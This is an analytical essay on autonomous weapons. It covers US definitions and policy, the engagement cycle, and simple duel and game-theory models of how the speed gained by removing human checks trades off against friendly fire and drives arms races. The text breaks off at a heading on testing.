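# Autonomous weapons faster than human decision: arms races, the value of speed and harm to the side that uses them

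## What an autonomous weapon is and how it attacks

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Examples include a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own and a drone that searches an area for radar transmitters and dives on the ones it finds. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaign group Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the definition covers equipment armed forces have owned for decades.

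Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because remote control has weaknesses. A piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to find the drone, and every command takes time to travel over it. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, counts removing that delay as a tactical advantage in itself. Some threats, such as a missile seconds from impact, leave no time for a human decision. But a weapon that fires before a person can judge the target can also hit the wrong one, and the force that fielded it may then suffer the losses.

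### One attack, step by step

An attack follows a series of steps called the engagement cycle, or in military slang the kill chain: detect, track, classify, decide, fire and assess. For example, a warship might go through these steps using Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, to defend itself against an anti-ship missile flying low over the water.

In the first step, detection, the radar sends out pulses and receives echoes from the missile, but also from waves, birds and passing aircraft. Software discards the weakest echoes. The crew can decide beforehand where the radar may search, but nobody inspects the echoes one by one. The software then joins successive echoes into a track, an estimate of the object's position, speed and direction. A sailor can watch the track on a screen.

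Next the computer classifies the track. Phalanx works mainly from speed and course. Larger air-defence systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A false alarm is a harmless or friendly object that the system classifies as a target. How much a crew can trust an alarm depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects the weapon observes. People can help a good deal at this step because they may know things the sensors cannot register, such as an airline timetable, a radio call from a damaged aircraft, or that the enemy has not flown all week.

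The word "decide" can mislead for a machine. The software compares the track with conditions that engineers and commanders set earlier, for example that the object is closing faster than a given speed and will pass within a given distance of the ship. If the conditions hold, the weapon may fire. Depending on the mode, a person must press a button first, can press one to stop the shot, or has no part in it.

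The machine then aims, times the shot and fires. A crew can cease fire but cannot call back a bullet, whereas the operator of some armed drones can still abort the attack until the final dive. In the last step, assessment, the sensors check whether the object is still flying, and if it is, the cycle starts again. A person who looks at the wreckage may learn what the object was, but usually too late to affect that attack. If the weapon has wrongly classified a friendly aircraft as a target, it will keep shooting at it until someone corrects the classification.

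A drone that hunts tanks goes through the same cycle, but it uses a camera instead of radar and image-recognition software instead of rules about speed. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) lists the parts such a weapon needs: a mobile platform, sensors, a processor that classifies what the sensors pick up, and an algorithm that starts the attack when a permitted target appears.

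### The loop and the US definitions

Most public debate describes the human role by its position relative to this cycle, or "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person vetoes it. With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither. These terms describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. C-RAM fits more than one official category, depending on the mode its crew selects.

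The official categories come from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped, but also that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to have little effect.

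Within this class, the directive defines a narrower one, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operators can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This wording limits how long stopping the attack can take, so a weapon with a stop button that nobody could press soon enough would hardly meet the definition.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition to its target. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely the missile's seeker will detect only the chosen target. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a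 type of tank, so a drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model would be autonomous.

The directive does not use the loop terms, so other writers have had to match them to its categories. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay on the law and security site Just Security, treats semi-autonomous as roughly "in the loop" and operator-supervised as closest to "on the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), written for members of Congress, also equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop".

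US policy does not require a person in the loop. The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A person can meet that requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The required human judgment may therefore end when a person activates the weapon, minutes or hours before it meets a target that nobody foresaw. The service's updated *Defense Primer* (2026) also states that US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

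### Three families of weapon

The oldest family is defensive guns and missiles with automatic modes, such as Phalanx. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based system for controlling air-defence missiles, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, also have modes in which the computer can launch unless the crew intervenes. Sauer calls defences like Phalanx automatic rather than autonomous because they repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits against incoming objects, though he concedes that the contrast is artificial and that autonomy is a continuum. Klare adds that Phalanx cannot go looking for targets and that operators are always present to take over. These limits reduce the damage Phalanx can do, but it is still a supervised autonomous weapon because in automatic mode it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

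Loitering munitions and other attack drones make up the second family. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Not all loitering munitions are autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that a munition is not autonomous if it only waits for a good moment to hit a target that a person has already designated. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, can instead loiter for several hours and attack any enemy radar it finds.

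Whether many newer drones count as autonomous depends on how crews use them. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software could keep a drone on course after it lost its radio signal. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces without a data link, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Just Security concludes from such cases that autonomy depends on a military's choice as well as on engineering. The difference may be a software setting, which people outside that military cannot see by inspecting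 the airframe.

The third family is decision-support software, which merges reports from satellites, drones and radars and proposes targets. A person then approves the targets, and a separate weapon strikes them. The US military's Maven Smart System is one example. Ukraine's Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, now combines drone video, friend-or-foe identification and other feeds in one network. Such software is not an autonomous weapon so long as a person really selects the targets. But it speeds up detection, tracking and classification, which leaves the person who must decide as the slowest part of the cycle.

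### Two meanings of "beyond human speed"

A single attack can be too quick to veto. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the warship's radar detects the missile at 6,000 metres and that the gun must open fire by the time the missile is 2,400 metres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers those 3,600 metres in 12 seconds. If the computer needs 4 seconds to track and classify it, the operator has 8 seconds to veto the attack. This veto window is the time between the machine's decision and its irreversible act. A missile three times as fast covers the same distance in 4 seconds, and the computer needs all 4, so the veto window is zero and having more operators would not help.

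Attacks can also be too numerous to review, even when each is slow enough for a person to check. If 40 drones approach over five minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, a single operator can check only ten. The force must then either hold its fire on the other 30 or accept the machine's classification of them unchecked. More people would help in this case, since four operators could check all 40 if the force had trained them and could divide the work. The same problem arises when software proposes targets to a headquarters faster than its staff can examine them, even if every strike formally needs a signature.

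US policy normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they select and engage equipment and not people. The weapons with the least time for supervision therefore get lighter review, presumably because an incoming missile is easier to recognise than a soldier and because the consequences of not firing are so serious.

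### The dispute of 2026

The definitions became a public issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive, and analysts began to argue over how much of it should change.

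A Just Security essay calls for clarifying the existing categories. Its best example, on the term "specific target group", is a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the operator's choice of target comes close to permission to hunt tanks, and the directive gives no rule for where one becomes the other. The essay also raises the question of which category would cover AI agents that plan military operations.

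The Pentagon's test for an autonomous weapon is what role a person has in targeting. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still apply this test to the drone or missile that strikes the target, even though the software commanding it increasingly chooses what to hit. They would extend the definition to any "agent", in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

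The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both keep the test of whether a weapon selects and engages targets without an operator. The existing text already covers part of the CSIS complaint. A missile that flies at a target chosen by software alone cannot count as semi-autonomous, because no person selected the target. The text leaves open whether the software itself must pass a weapons review, as the directive does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". The case for a change looks good on that narrower point.

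Sources agree less about what is already in the field. Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U drone autonomous, and Just Security describes it as reportedly able to perceive, select and attack targets with no operator. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but elsewhere in the same paper it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The V2U's capability is better treated as reported than as established.

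### How the weapon can hurt its owner

Friendly fire, also called fratricide, is an attack on one's own or allied forces. It is the most direct of three kinds of harm to the side that deploys autonomous weapons. US Patriot batteries shot down allied and American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sauer expects autonomous weapons to be capable of fratricide at a much higher tempo than weapons under human control, and he sees this as a reason for militaries themselves to keep people in the decision.

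Killing civilians is first of all a wrong to the people killed. It can also undermine the aims of the force responsible, if that force depends on local cooperation, allies who lend bases, or voters at home. A commander may lose more from such a strike than the intended target was worth.

The third harm is escalation that no leader chose. When two sides field automated systems, each may react to the other before people can intervene, in what is called a flash war. Sauer compares this to costly, unforeseen interactions between trading algorithms on stock markets, and notes that nobody can test in advance how two adversaries' systems will behave together.

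The directive's term for error, "unintended engagement", covers only some of these harms. It means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This includes friendly fire but not civilian deaths within those limits, though such deaths may still turn a population against the army that caused them. Escalation can also fall outside the term. If a battery shoots down the kind of aircraft its commander told it to shoot down, that is not an unintended engagement, even if the other side responds by going to war.

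## What speed is worth in a fight

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon, and many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water for that reason. Radar waves bend slightly towards the Earth's surface, so engineers calculate the horizon as if the Earth's radius were a third larger than it is. The formula given by RF Essentials, a radio-engineering reference site, then reduces to a short rule for the distance in kilometres, with both heights in metres:

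distance ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

With the antenna at 16 metres and the missile at 4 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or 24.7 km. A missile flying at 280 metres per second covers that in about 88 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 metres per second takes about 25.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software needs 10 seconds to track and classify the missile, that the ship's interceptor averages 800 metres per second, and that the captain wants to hit the missile at least 8 km away to leave room for a second shot. The interceptor takes 10 seconds to fly 8 km, while the slower missile covers 2.8 km, so the interceptor must launch when the missile is 10.8 km away, about 50 seconds after detection. The software uses 10 of those seconds, which leaves a person about 40 seconds to decide.

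The ship must launch its interceptor when the faster missile is 18 km away, 7 seconds after detection, but the software is still classifying the missile then. If the ship fires automatically as soon as the software is ready, the interceptor meets the missile about 6.5 km from the ship. If a person takes another 10 seconds to approve the shot, the interceptor meets it about 2 km away, and the ship probably gets no second shot.

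A navy can also gain time by detecting the missile earlier. Raising the antenna to 30 metres extends the radar's horizon by 6 km, which adds 22 seconds of warning against the slower missile but only 6 against the faster one. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of 234 km, which gives nearly four minutes' warning of even the faster missile if the radar can pick out something so small among the waves. But a ship cannot count on always having such an aircraft overhead, and many countries have none. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2015) put speed first among three possible reasons for taking people out of targeting decisions, and counted at least 30 countries that already had defences with supervised autonomous modes.

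### More targets than one person can approve

If 20 drones reach a base within one minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only six shots. The other 14 drones get through even if every approved shot hits. An automatic mode that stopped 70% of the drones would let only six through. The operator would do better only if the automatic mode stopped fewer than 30%.

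Instead of adding operators, the base could have one operator approve attacks on the drones in groups of five. That takes only four decisions, but the operator would also approve an attack on any friendly drone flying in a group. Or the machine could attack the clear cases and refer up to six doubtful ones to the operator, which works if the software can tell which cases are doubtful.

An attacker can defeat most of these arrangements by sending more drones. Klare reports that supporters of autonomous swarms expect coordinated "wolfpacks" of cheap machines to overwhelm enemy defences and bring a quick victory. A defender who approves each shot can stop only a fixed number of drones at a time, and an enemy who learns that number can buy enough drones to exceed it.

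US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran in early 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to reach this pace. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a commentary of September 2026, says that the Maven software makes targeting decisions ten times faster "without sacrificing analytical judgement", but it offers no measurement of that judgement. The strike count doesn't show whether faster decisions preserve judgement either, because staffs usually prepare the targets for a first day of bombing long in advance.

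### A duel between a fast side and an accurate side

Greater speed usually reduces accuracy. *Stochastic Duels* (Williams and Ancker, 1963) provides a simple model for weighing one against the other. Two opponents fire at each other until one is dead. Both start at the same moment with unloaded weapons and have unlimited ammunition. Each has a fixed probability of hitting with every shot, and the times between shots are random.

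In *The Status of Developments in the Theory of Stochastic Duels*, Ancker (1966) explained that the problem becomes easy if the two sides are imagined firing at separate practice targets instead of at each other. The side that hits its target first would have won the duel, because its opponent would not have been able to fire any later shots.

Each side then needs only one number, its kill rate, which is its shots per second multiplied by the chance that a shot destroys its target. Call the kill rates a and b, and let the times between shots follow an exponential distribution, which means that a shot is equally likely in the next instant however long ago the last one was. The chance that side A scores a kill in a very short time dt is a·dt. The chance that neither side has scored by time t is e^−(a+b)t. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible t gives

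P(A wins) = ∫ a·e^−(a+b)t dt = a/(a+b)

So if A's killing shots come three times as often as B's, the first killing shot is A's three times out of four.

A side that has a person check each target might fire once every 10 seconds and hit with a probability of 0.8, for a kill rate of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per second. Without the check, it fires every 2 seconds but hits only half the time, for a kill rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per second. Against an enemy whose kill rate is 0.08, it wins 0.08/0.16, or 50%, of its duels with the check and 0.25/0.33, or 76%, without it. These figures are illustrative, and no armed force has published comparable figures for firing with and without a check.

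Better accuracy could not close this gap. A side that fires every 10 seconds and never misses has a kill rate of 0.1 per second. If the check raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, the side must still fire every 3.2 seconds to match its kill rate without the check, which leaves a person 1.2 seconds per target. The Lowy Institute gives an older example of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The Gatling gun of the American Civil War fired 300 rounds a minute, against three for a rifled musket. At that ratio, the gun would have matched the musket's kill rate with one hundredth of the musket's accuracy.

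The faster side's chance of winning depends only slightly on how the time between shots varies. *Stochastic Duels--II* (Williams, 1963) analyzes a duel between equally accurate sides, one of which fires twice as fast. The simple formula gives the faster side a 67% chance of winning. If the shots come at more regular intervals than the formula assumes, the chance is 72%.

Numbers matter more when many weapons fight on each side. Williams showed that a large battle in which everyone can fire at everyone approximately follows a law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. A force's strength under this law is its kill rate multiplied by the square of its numbers. The fast side's kill rate in the example is 3.1 times the slow side's, so it can match an enemy that has about 1.8 times as many weapons. It could match 3.1 times as many only where the ground lets just one pair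 fight at a time.

### Ammunition, missile flight and the first shot

Ancker also calculated how the results change when the model's generous assumptions fail, and some of the changes are large. They are easy to apply to the same example when firing times are exponential.

Scarce ammunition hurts the fast side most. If it has a single missile and the enemy has plenty, its chance of winning falls from 76% to 43%. The slower side with a single missile wins 44% of the time, so speed no longer gives an advantage. With two missiles, the fast side wins 62% of the time and the slower side 49%. A battery down to its last interceptors therefore has a purely military reason to slow down and check.

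A time limit favours the fast side. If the fight can last only 5 seconds, for example because the target then flies out of range, the fast side kills its enemy in 61% of cases and the slow side does so in 28%.

Missiles also take time to arrive, and a missile in the air can kill after the crew that launched it is dead. If every missile flies for 5 seconds, the fast side kills its enemy before the enemy has launched a killing shot in 51% of duels and loses outright in 7%. Both sides die in the other 42%. The fast side's chance of surviving is 51%, compared with 34% for the slow side under the same conditions. Flight time therefore shrinks the gain from speed from 26 percentage points to 17.

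Firing first can be worth more than firing often. *The Mathematical Analysis of a Simple Duel* (Groves, 1964) describes a duel between a poor shot, who fires five times a minute and hits one time in five, and a marksman, who fires twice a minute and hits four times in five. The poor shot gets a 30-second head start, enough to fire three rounds, which have a 49% chance of ending the duel before the marksman fires. The poor shot wins 53% of the time, the marksman wins 46%, and in the rest both die. If both opened fire together, Groves's method would give the poor shot only an 11% chance of winning. Much of the value of an automatic weapon may therefore come from firing first. A force might keep some of that value by letting the machine prepare the shot, so that a person only has to approve it.

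### How much friendly fire the gain could justify

A weapon that fires sooner on less evidence will sometimes hit its own side. On a purely numerical reckoning, a commander should accept this when

gain in the chance of winning × cost of losing > added friendly losses

Suppose a side that loses the fight loses 10 aircraft. Speed raises its chance of winning from 50% to 76%, which saves 0.26 × 10, or about 2.6 aircraft on average. The faster mode is therefore worth using if it shoots down one friendly aircraft per fight, but not if it shoots down three.

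The limit depends heavily on how strong the enemy is. The table shows the calculation repeated for a much weaker and a much stronger enemy, with the same two weapons and the same 10 aircraft at stake.

| Enemy's kill rate (per second) | Slower side wins | Faster side wins | Highest acceptable friendly losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 95% | 98% | 0.3 aircraft |
| 0.08 | 50% | 76% | 2.6 aircraft |
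| 1.0 | 7% | 20% | 1.3 aircraft |

Against the weak enemy, the slower mode wins nearly every time anyway, and losing one friendly aircraft in every three fights would cancel the benefit of speed. Fast modes are easiest to justify in an even fight. A country far ahead of its enemy gains the least from them, though it may also be best able to afford them.

Friendly aircraft that a battery shoots down when nobody is attacking also count against the 2.6. If the battery stays in automatic mode for 100 days and fights on only one of them, the total includes those it shoots down on the other 99 days.

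A high kill rate also endangers friendly aircraft. Suppose the software classifies a friendly formation as hostile and the crew needs 10 seconds to notice and stop the weapon. At a kill rate of 0.08 per second, the weapon destroys an average of 0.8 aircraft in that time. At 0.25 it destroys 2.5, a loss nearly as large as the benefit of speed in the even fight. Losses may also vary widely from fight to fight, because software that misidentifies one aircraft of a given type will probably misidentify the next. A force could go nine fights without an accident and lose ten aircraft in the tenth.

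### Infantry behind their own barrage

Armies made a trade-off of this kind in the First World War. In a creeping barrage, the artillery laid a line of exploding shells in front of its own infantry and moved the line forward in steps, often of 50 to 100 yards every few minutes. The shells kept the defenders in their dugouts, but once the line had passed, the defenders could quickly carry their machine guns up and open fire. To reach the trench before that happened, the attackers had to walk close behind the shells, where a round that fell short would land among them.

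Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, states that losses to friendly fire could be lower than losses from hanging back until the defenders emerged. Rowland Feilding, a British officer who served on the Western Front from 1915 to the end of the war, made the same comparison from experience. *Learning curves*, an article on the British army of the period, recounts that his battalion's attack on the Somme in September 1916 failed because the guns had missed a German trench close to the British line. Two years later he wrote that it was "generally better economy to risk a few casualties from our own fire" than to have the artillery shoot too far ahead for the sake of safety.

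Nobody knows how many casualties friendly fire has caused, because armies recorded such cases badly and commanders had reasons to leave them out of reports. In *Amicicide*, a US Army study, Shrader (1982) estimated that it caused perhaps less than 2% of casualties in modern war, but he called his conclusions speculative. The French general Alexandre Percin alleged after the First World War that French artillery had killed some 75,000 French soldiers. Shrader considers the figure somewhat suspect because Percin was attacking the high command. He calculates that it would be 1.5% of French casualties, but that total includes the wounded. The 75,000 would be about 5% of the roughly 1.4 million French soldiers who died.

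A creeping barrage could also hit its own infantry without giving them much of the protection that was supposed to make up for that risk. NZHistory's *The creeping barrage* describes how the method worked well at Messines in 1917 but failed on 12 October that year at Bellevue Spur, where the guns stood in waterlogged mud. The barrage was ragged and gave the infantry little protection, and in places the first shells fell short and killed and injured New Zealand troops. An automatic defence can fail in the same way if one fault, such as a bad radar picture, makes it both miss enemies and hit friends.

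The precedent supports the arithmetic better than it supports autonomous weapons. Feilding's men faced the German machine guns themselves, so they gained from the risk they took. They also knew the timetable of the barrage and could keep further back if the shells were falling short. A pilot flying home past an automatic battery gains much less from the speed that endangers him, and may not know which mode the crew has selected.

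### The case for automatic defence

The case for fast weapons is strongest when they defend people against an incoming missile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hit on a ship kills 30 sailors on average, and that automatic mode raises the chance of stopping the missile from 30% to 80%. Automatic mode would then save an average of 15 lives per missile. The real gain depends on how often interceptors hit, and Patriot's record against missiles has to be weighed alongside its record against friendly aircraft. Still, when people would respond too late, a moderately reliable machine is a large improvement.

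Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept this. Sauer, who argued in 2016 for a ban, thought a treaty might reasonably exempt defences whose sole purpose is to protect human life by attacking only incoming munitions. He also quoted Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, who said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time". Work's examples were cyber and electronic warfare, but his description also fits missile defence.

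Supporters also expect robotic forces to reduce their own side's casualties, and they point out that machines do not tire or feel rage or a wish for revenge. The Lowy Institute cites simulated dogfights, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which AI agents flew F-16s through manoeuvres that a human pilot could not physically withstand. The simulations are good evidence of faster flying and shooting, but weaker evidence about fights in crowded airspace, because the other aircraft in a simulated duel is always the enemy.

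Autonomy can raise a kill rate without making anything faster. A remotely piloted drone that has lost its radio link has a kill rate of zero, so software that can finish the attack alone helps at any speed. Homeland Security Newswire relates a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had sent ten drones to find and attack targets without a human in the loop. According to the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drones were cut off from communications and relied on onboard AI, and they reportedly killed Russian soldiers. If the account is right, these drones were useful because they resisted jamming, and a longer pause before each attack might not have made them much less useful.

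Speed in adopting AI is different again. When Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, said in early 2026 that the Pentagon had to "accelerate like hell" to win, he was talking about how quickly the armed forces should take up AI and autonomy. A force can buy such software quickly and still set it to wait for a person's decision.

Removing the crew can weaken the argument for firing fast. Sauer notes that some supporters expect machines to hold their fire longer because they have no instinct of self-preservation. The acceptance condition also favors holding fire. If losing the fight means losing one cheap drone instead of 10 aircraft, the gain of 26 percentage points is worth only about a quarter of a drone, and hardly any friendly loss is acceptable in exchange.

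### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 76% figure holds only while the enemy's kill rate stays at 0.08, but the enemy can speed up too. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, by a roboticist who campaigns for human control, calls it "blinkered" to count the advantages of autonomous weapons without considering what happens when rivals catch up.

Friendly fire also does harm beyond the people killed and aircraft lost. Shrader found that such incidents generally had only a passing effect on major operations but often devastated morale and the ground troops' confidence in the aircraft, guns and tanks supporting them. Lost confidence can change the result of the next fight. Suppose the fast battery shoots down one friendly aircraft, well within its limit of 2.6, and other pilots then stay out of its area. If their absence lets the enemy double its kill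 rate to 0.16, the fast side wins 61% of its fights instead of 76%. Its gain over the slower mode with full air support is then 11 percentage points, worth 1.1 aircraft, and the loss of the one aircraft cancels nearly all of that gain.

Allies can react more strongly to a shootdown than one's own pilots can, because they can leave. The condition counts an allied aircraft as equal to one's own, but the ally never agreed to the risk and may respond by grounding its aircraft, closing a base or demanding that the battery switch to a slower mode. A commander who depends on allied bases should therefore set the limit well below the number of aircraft the condition allows.

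Harm to civilians does not belong in the formula. A commander may expose soldiers to some risk from their own guns to win, as Feilding's superiors did, but international humanitarian law limits harm to civilians separately. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Sauer doubts that software will be able to make these judgements in the foreseeable future. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, an Australian commentary, describes a conflict between the pressure to remove people to gain speed and the legal requirement for informed human judgement in targeting. It cites Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions for that requirement, but Article 36 concerns the legal review of new weapons, and the duty to take precautions in an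 attack is in Article 57. The conflict is real under either article. A fast weapon is easier to reconcile with the law when it fires at missiles over open sea than when it searches a town for vehicles.

Because of these objections, informed critics reject unrestricted autonomy, but they do not deny that speed is useful. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, concedes that autonomy's military value is hard to give up but argues that the strategic and ethical risks are greater. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) likewise says that machine-run combat has clear competitive advantages but that losing human control could be catastrophic.

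In some fights speed is not an advantage. Two opponents who are closing on each other shoot more accurately with every second, whereas the simple duel assumes that accuracy stays the same. *A Versatile Stochastic Duel Game* (2019) analyses a contest in which each side can shoot or wait and both know how the chances change. The best moment to fire is when the two sides' chances of hitting first add up to one.

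Suppose each side has a single shot. If A fires and misses, B can walk up and win for certain. If A waits and B fires, A wins whenever B misses. A should therefore wait while B's chance of missing is greater than A's chance of hitting. If A's chance of hitting starts at zero and grows by 5 percentage points per second, and B's grows by 3, A should fire after 12.5 seconds, when the two add up to 100% and A hits with a probability of 62.5%. If A fired after 5 seconds, it would hit only 25% of the time and lose the other 75%. A machine that can react in a thousandth of a second gains nothing here by firing early.

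The chances in this contest are only chances of hitting, since both sides already know who the enemy is. An air-defence crew often does not know, and may find out by waiting. In another ten seconds an aircraft may answer the IFF query or turn towards a civilian airport. If the aircraft is still far enough away, waiting those ten seconds adds very little to the crew's risk.

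## How the advantage of speed becomes an arms race

In the last section's duel, one side could drop the human check while its enemy kept fighting at the same pace, but a real enemy can drop the check too. Suppose both sides have the same weapon, with a slow mode in which a person checks each target and a fast mode without the check. Each side chooses its mode before the fight, without seeing the other's choice. The losing side loses 10 aircraft, as before. A side in fast mode also shoots down one of its own aircraft per fight on average, whoever wins.

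If both sides stay slow, each wins half the time and loses an average of 5 aircraft. If both go fast, their gains in speed cancel out, so each still wins half the time but loses an average of 6. If only one goes fast, the duel formula gives it a 76% chance of winning. It loses an average of 3.4 aircraft, 2.4 through defeat and one through friendly fire, while its slow opponent loses 7.6. The table gives one side's average loss per fight.

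| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Own side is slow | 5 aircraft | 7.6 aircraft |
| Own side is fast | 3.4 aircraft | 6 aircraft |

Going fast saves a side 1.6 aircraft whichever mode its rival picks. Both sides therefore go fast and lose 6 aircraft each, instead of the 5 each they would lose by staying slow. Each side shoots down the extra aircraft itself. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who both confess although both would do better by keeping silent. A promise to stay slow does not solve it, because a side that secretly broke the promise would cut its losses from 5 to 3.4.

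### How much friendly fire closes the trap

Leaving friendly fire aside, speed saves a side about 2.6 aircraft per fight, whether the rival is fast or slow. The trap therefore exists only if a fast side loses fewer aircraft than that to friendly fire. If it loses 3, each side does better in slow mode whatever the other does, and both stay slow without any agreement.

Engineers can therefore increase both sides' losses by making the software safer. If better software cuts friendly fire from 3 aircraft per fight to 2, each side switches to fast mode and loses 7 aircraft per fight instead of 5. Further improvements reduce these losses, but in this model two fast sides never do better than two slow ones, partly because one side's victory in a duel is always the other's defeat. Missile defences are different because two navies that can both stop incoming missiles may both lose fewer sailors.

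The limit of 2.6 is about a quarter of the losses from a defeat. If a defeat meant losing 100 aircraft, each side would accept up to 26 friendly losses for the sake of speed. A country fighting for its survival will therefore tolerate much worse software than one fighting a limited war far from home.

The two sides may also value their own losses differently. Suppose one government counts each friendly-fire loss as three losses, while its rival counts it as one. The first government stays slow and loses 7.6 aircraft per fight, while its rival loses 3.4. The first government has chosen correctly by its own values, but its generals will find the result hard to defend.

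### The fear that a rival is already fast

Governments may have reasons not to be the first to hand lethal decisions to machines. In 2016, Robert Work said that the United States would leave such decisions to people except where events move too fast for people to react. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes him as adding that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines", and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete.

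A small change to the example reproduces his position. Suppose the first side to go fast suffers an extra loss equivalent to 2 aircraft, for instance because allies close their bases to it, and a side answering a fast rival suffers no extra loss. Against a slow rival, going fast now means a loss equivalent to 5.4 aircraft, compared with 5 for staying slow. Against a fast rival, going fast still means losing 6 aircraft instead of 7.6. Both sides can now stay slow as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

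They need a great deal of trust, however. If p is the chance that the rival has already gone fast, the average losses are

staying slow: 5 + 2.6p

going fast: 5.4 + 0.6p

Going fast is the better choice once the chance that the rival is fast exceeds about 20%. So a government that is 75% sure its rival is still slow will go fast. If the rival makes the same calculation, both go fast, although both would have preferred that both stay slow.

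The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a general problem he called the security dilemma. In the example, a side that goes fast only to protect its own aircraft raises its rival's losses from 5 to 7.6. The rival can't tell whether the motive was defensive, and its losses are the same either way.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the security dilemma fits military AI well. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) also reports the political scientist Charles Glaser's objection that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, because it may deter an attack. It is a mistake when the rival's response leaves the first state no safer than before. Scharre's historical example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it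 partly out of fear of French work on gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant military advantage.

Autonomy makes the dilemma worse because it is hard to observe. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that a government can count its rival's aircraft and tanks but can hardly tell whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. It is also hard to tell which mode a weapon will run in, because the mode may be a software setting. Each government has to estimate p from speeches, arms fairs, intelligence reports and the occasional wrecked weapon, and in the example an estimate of one in five is enough.

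### Why testing gets cut

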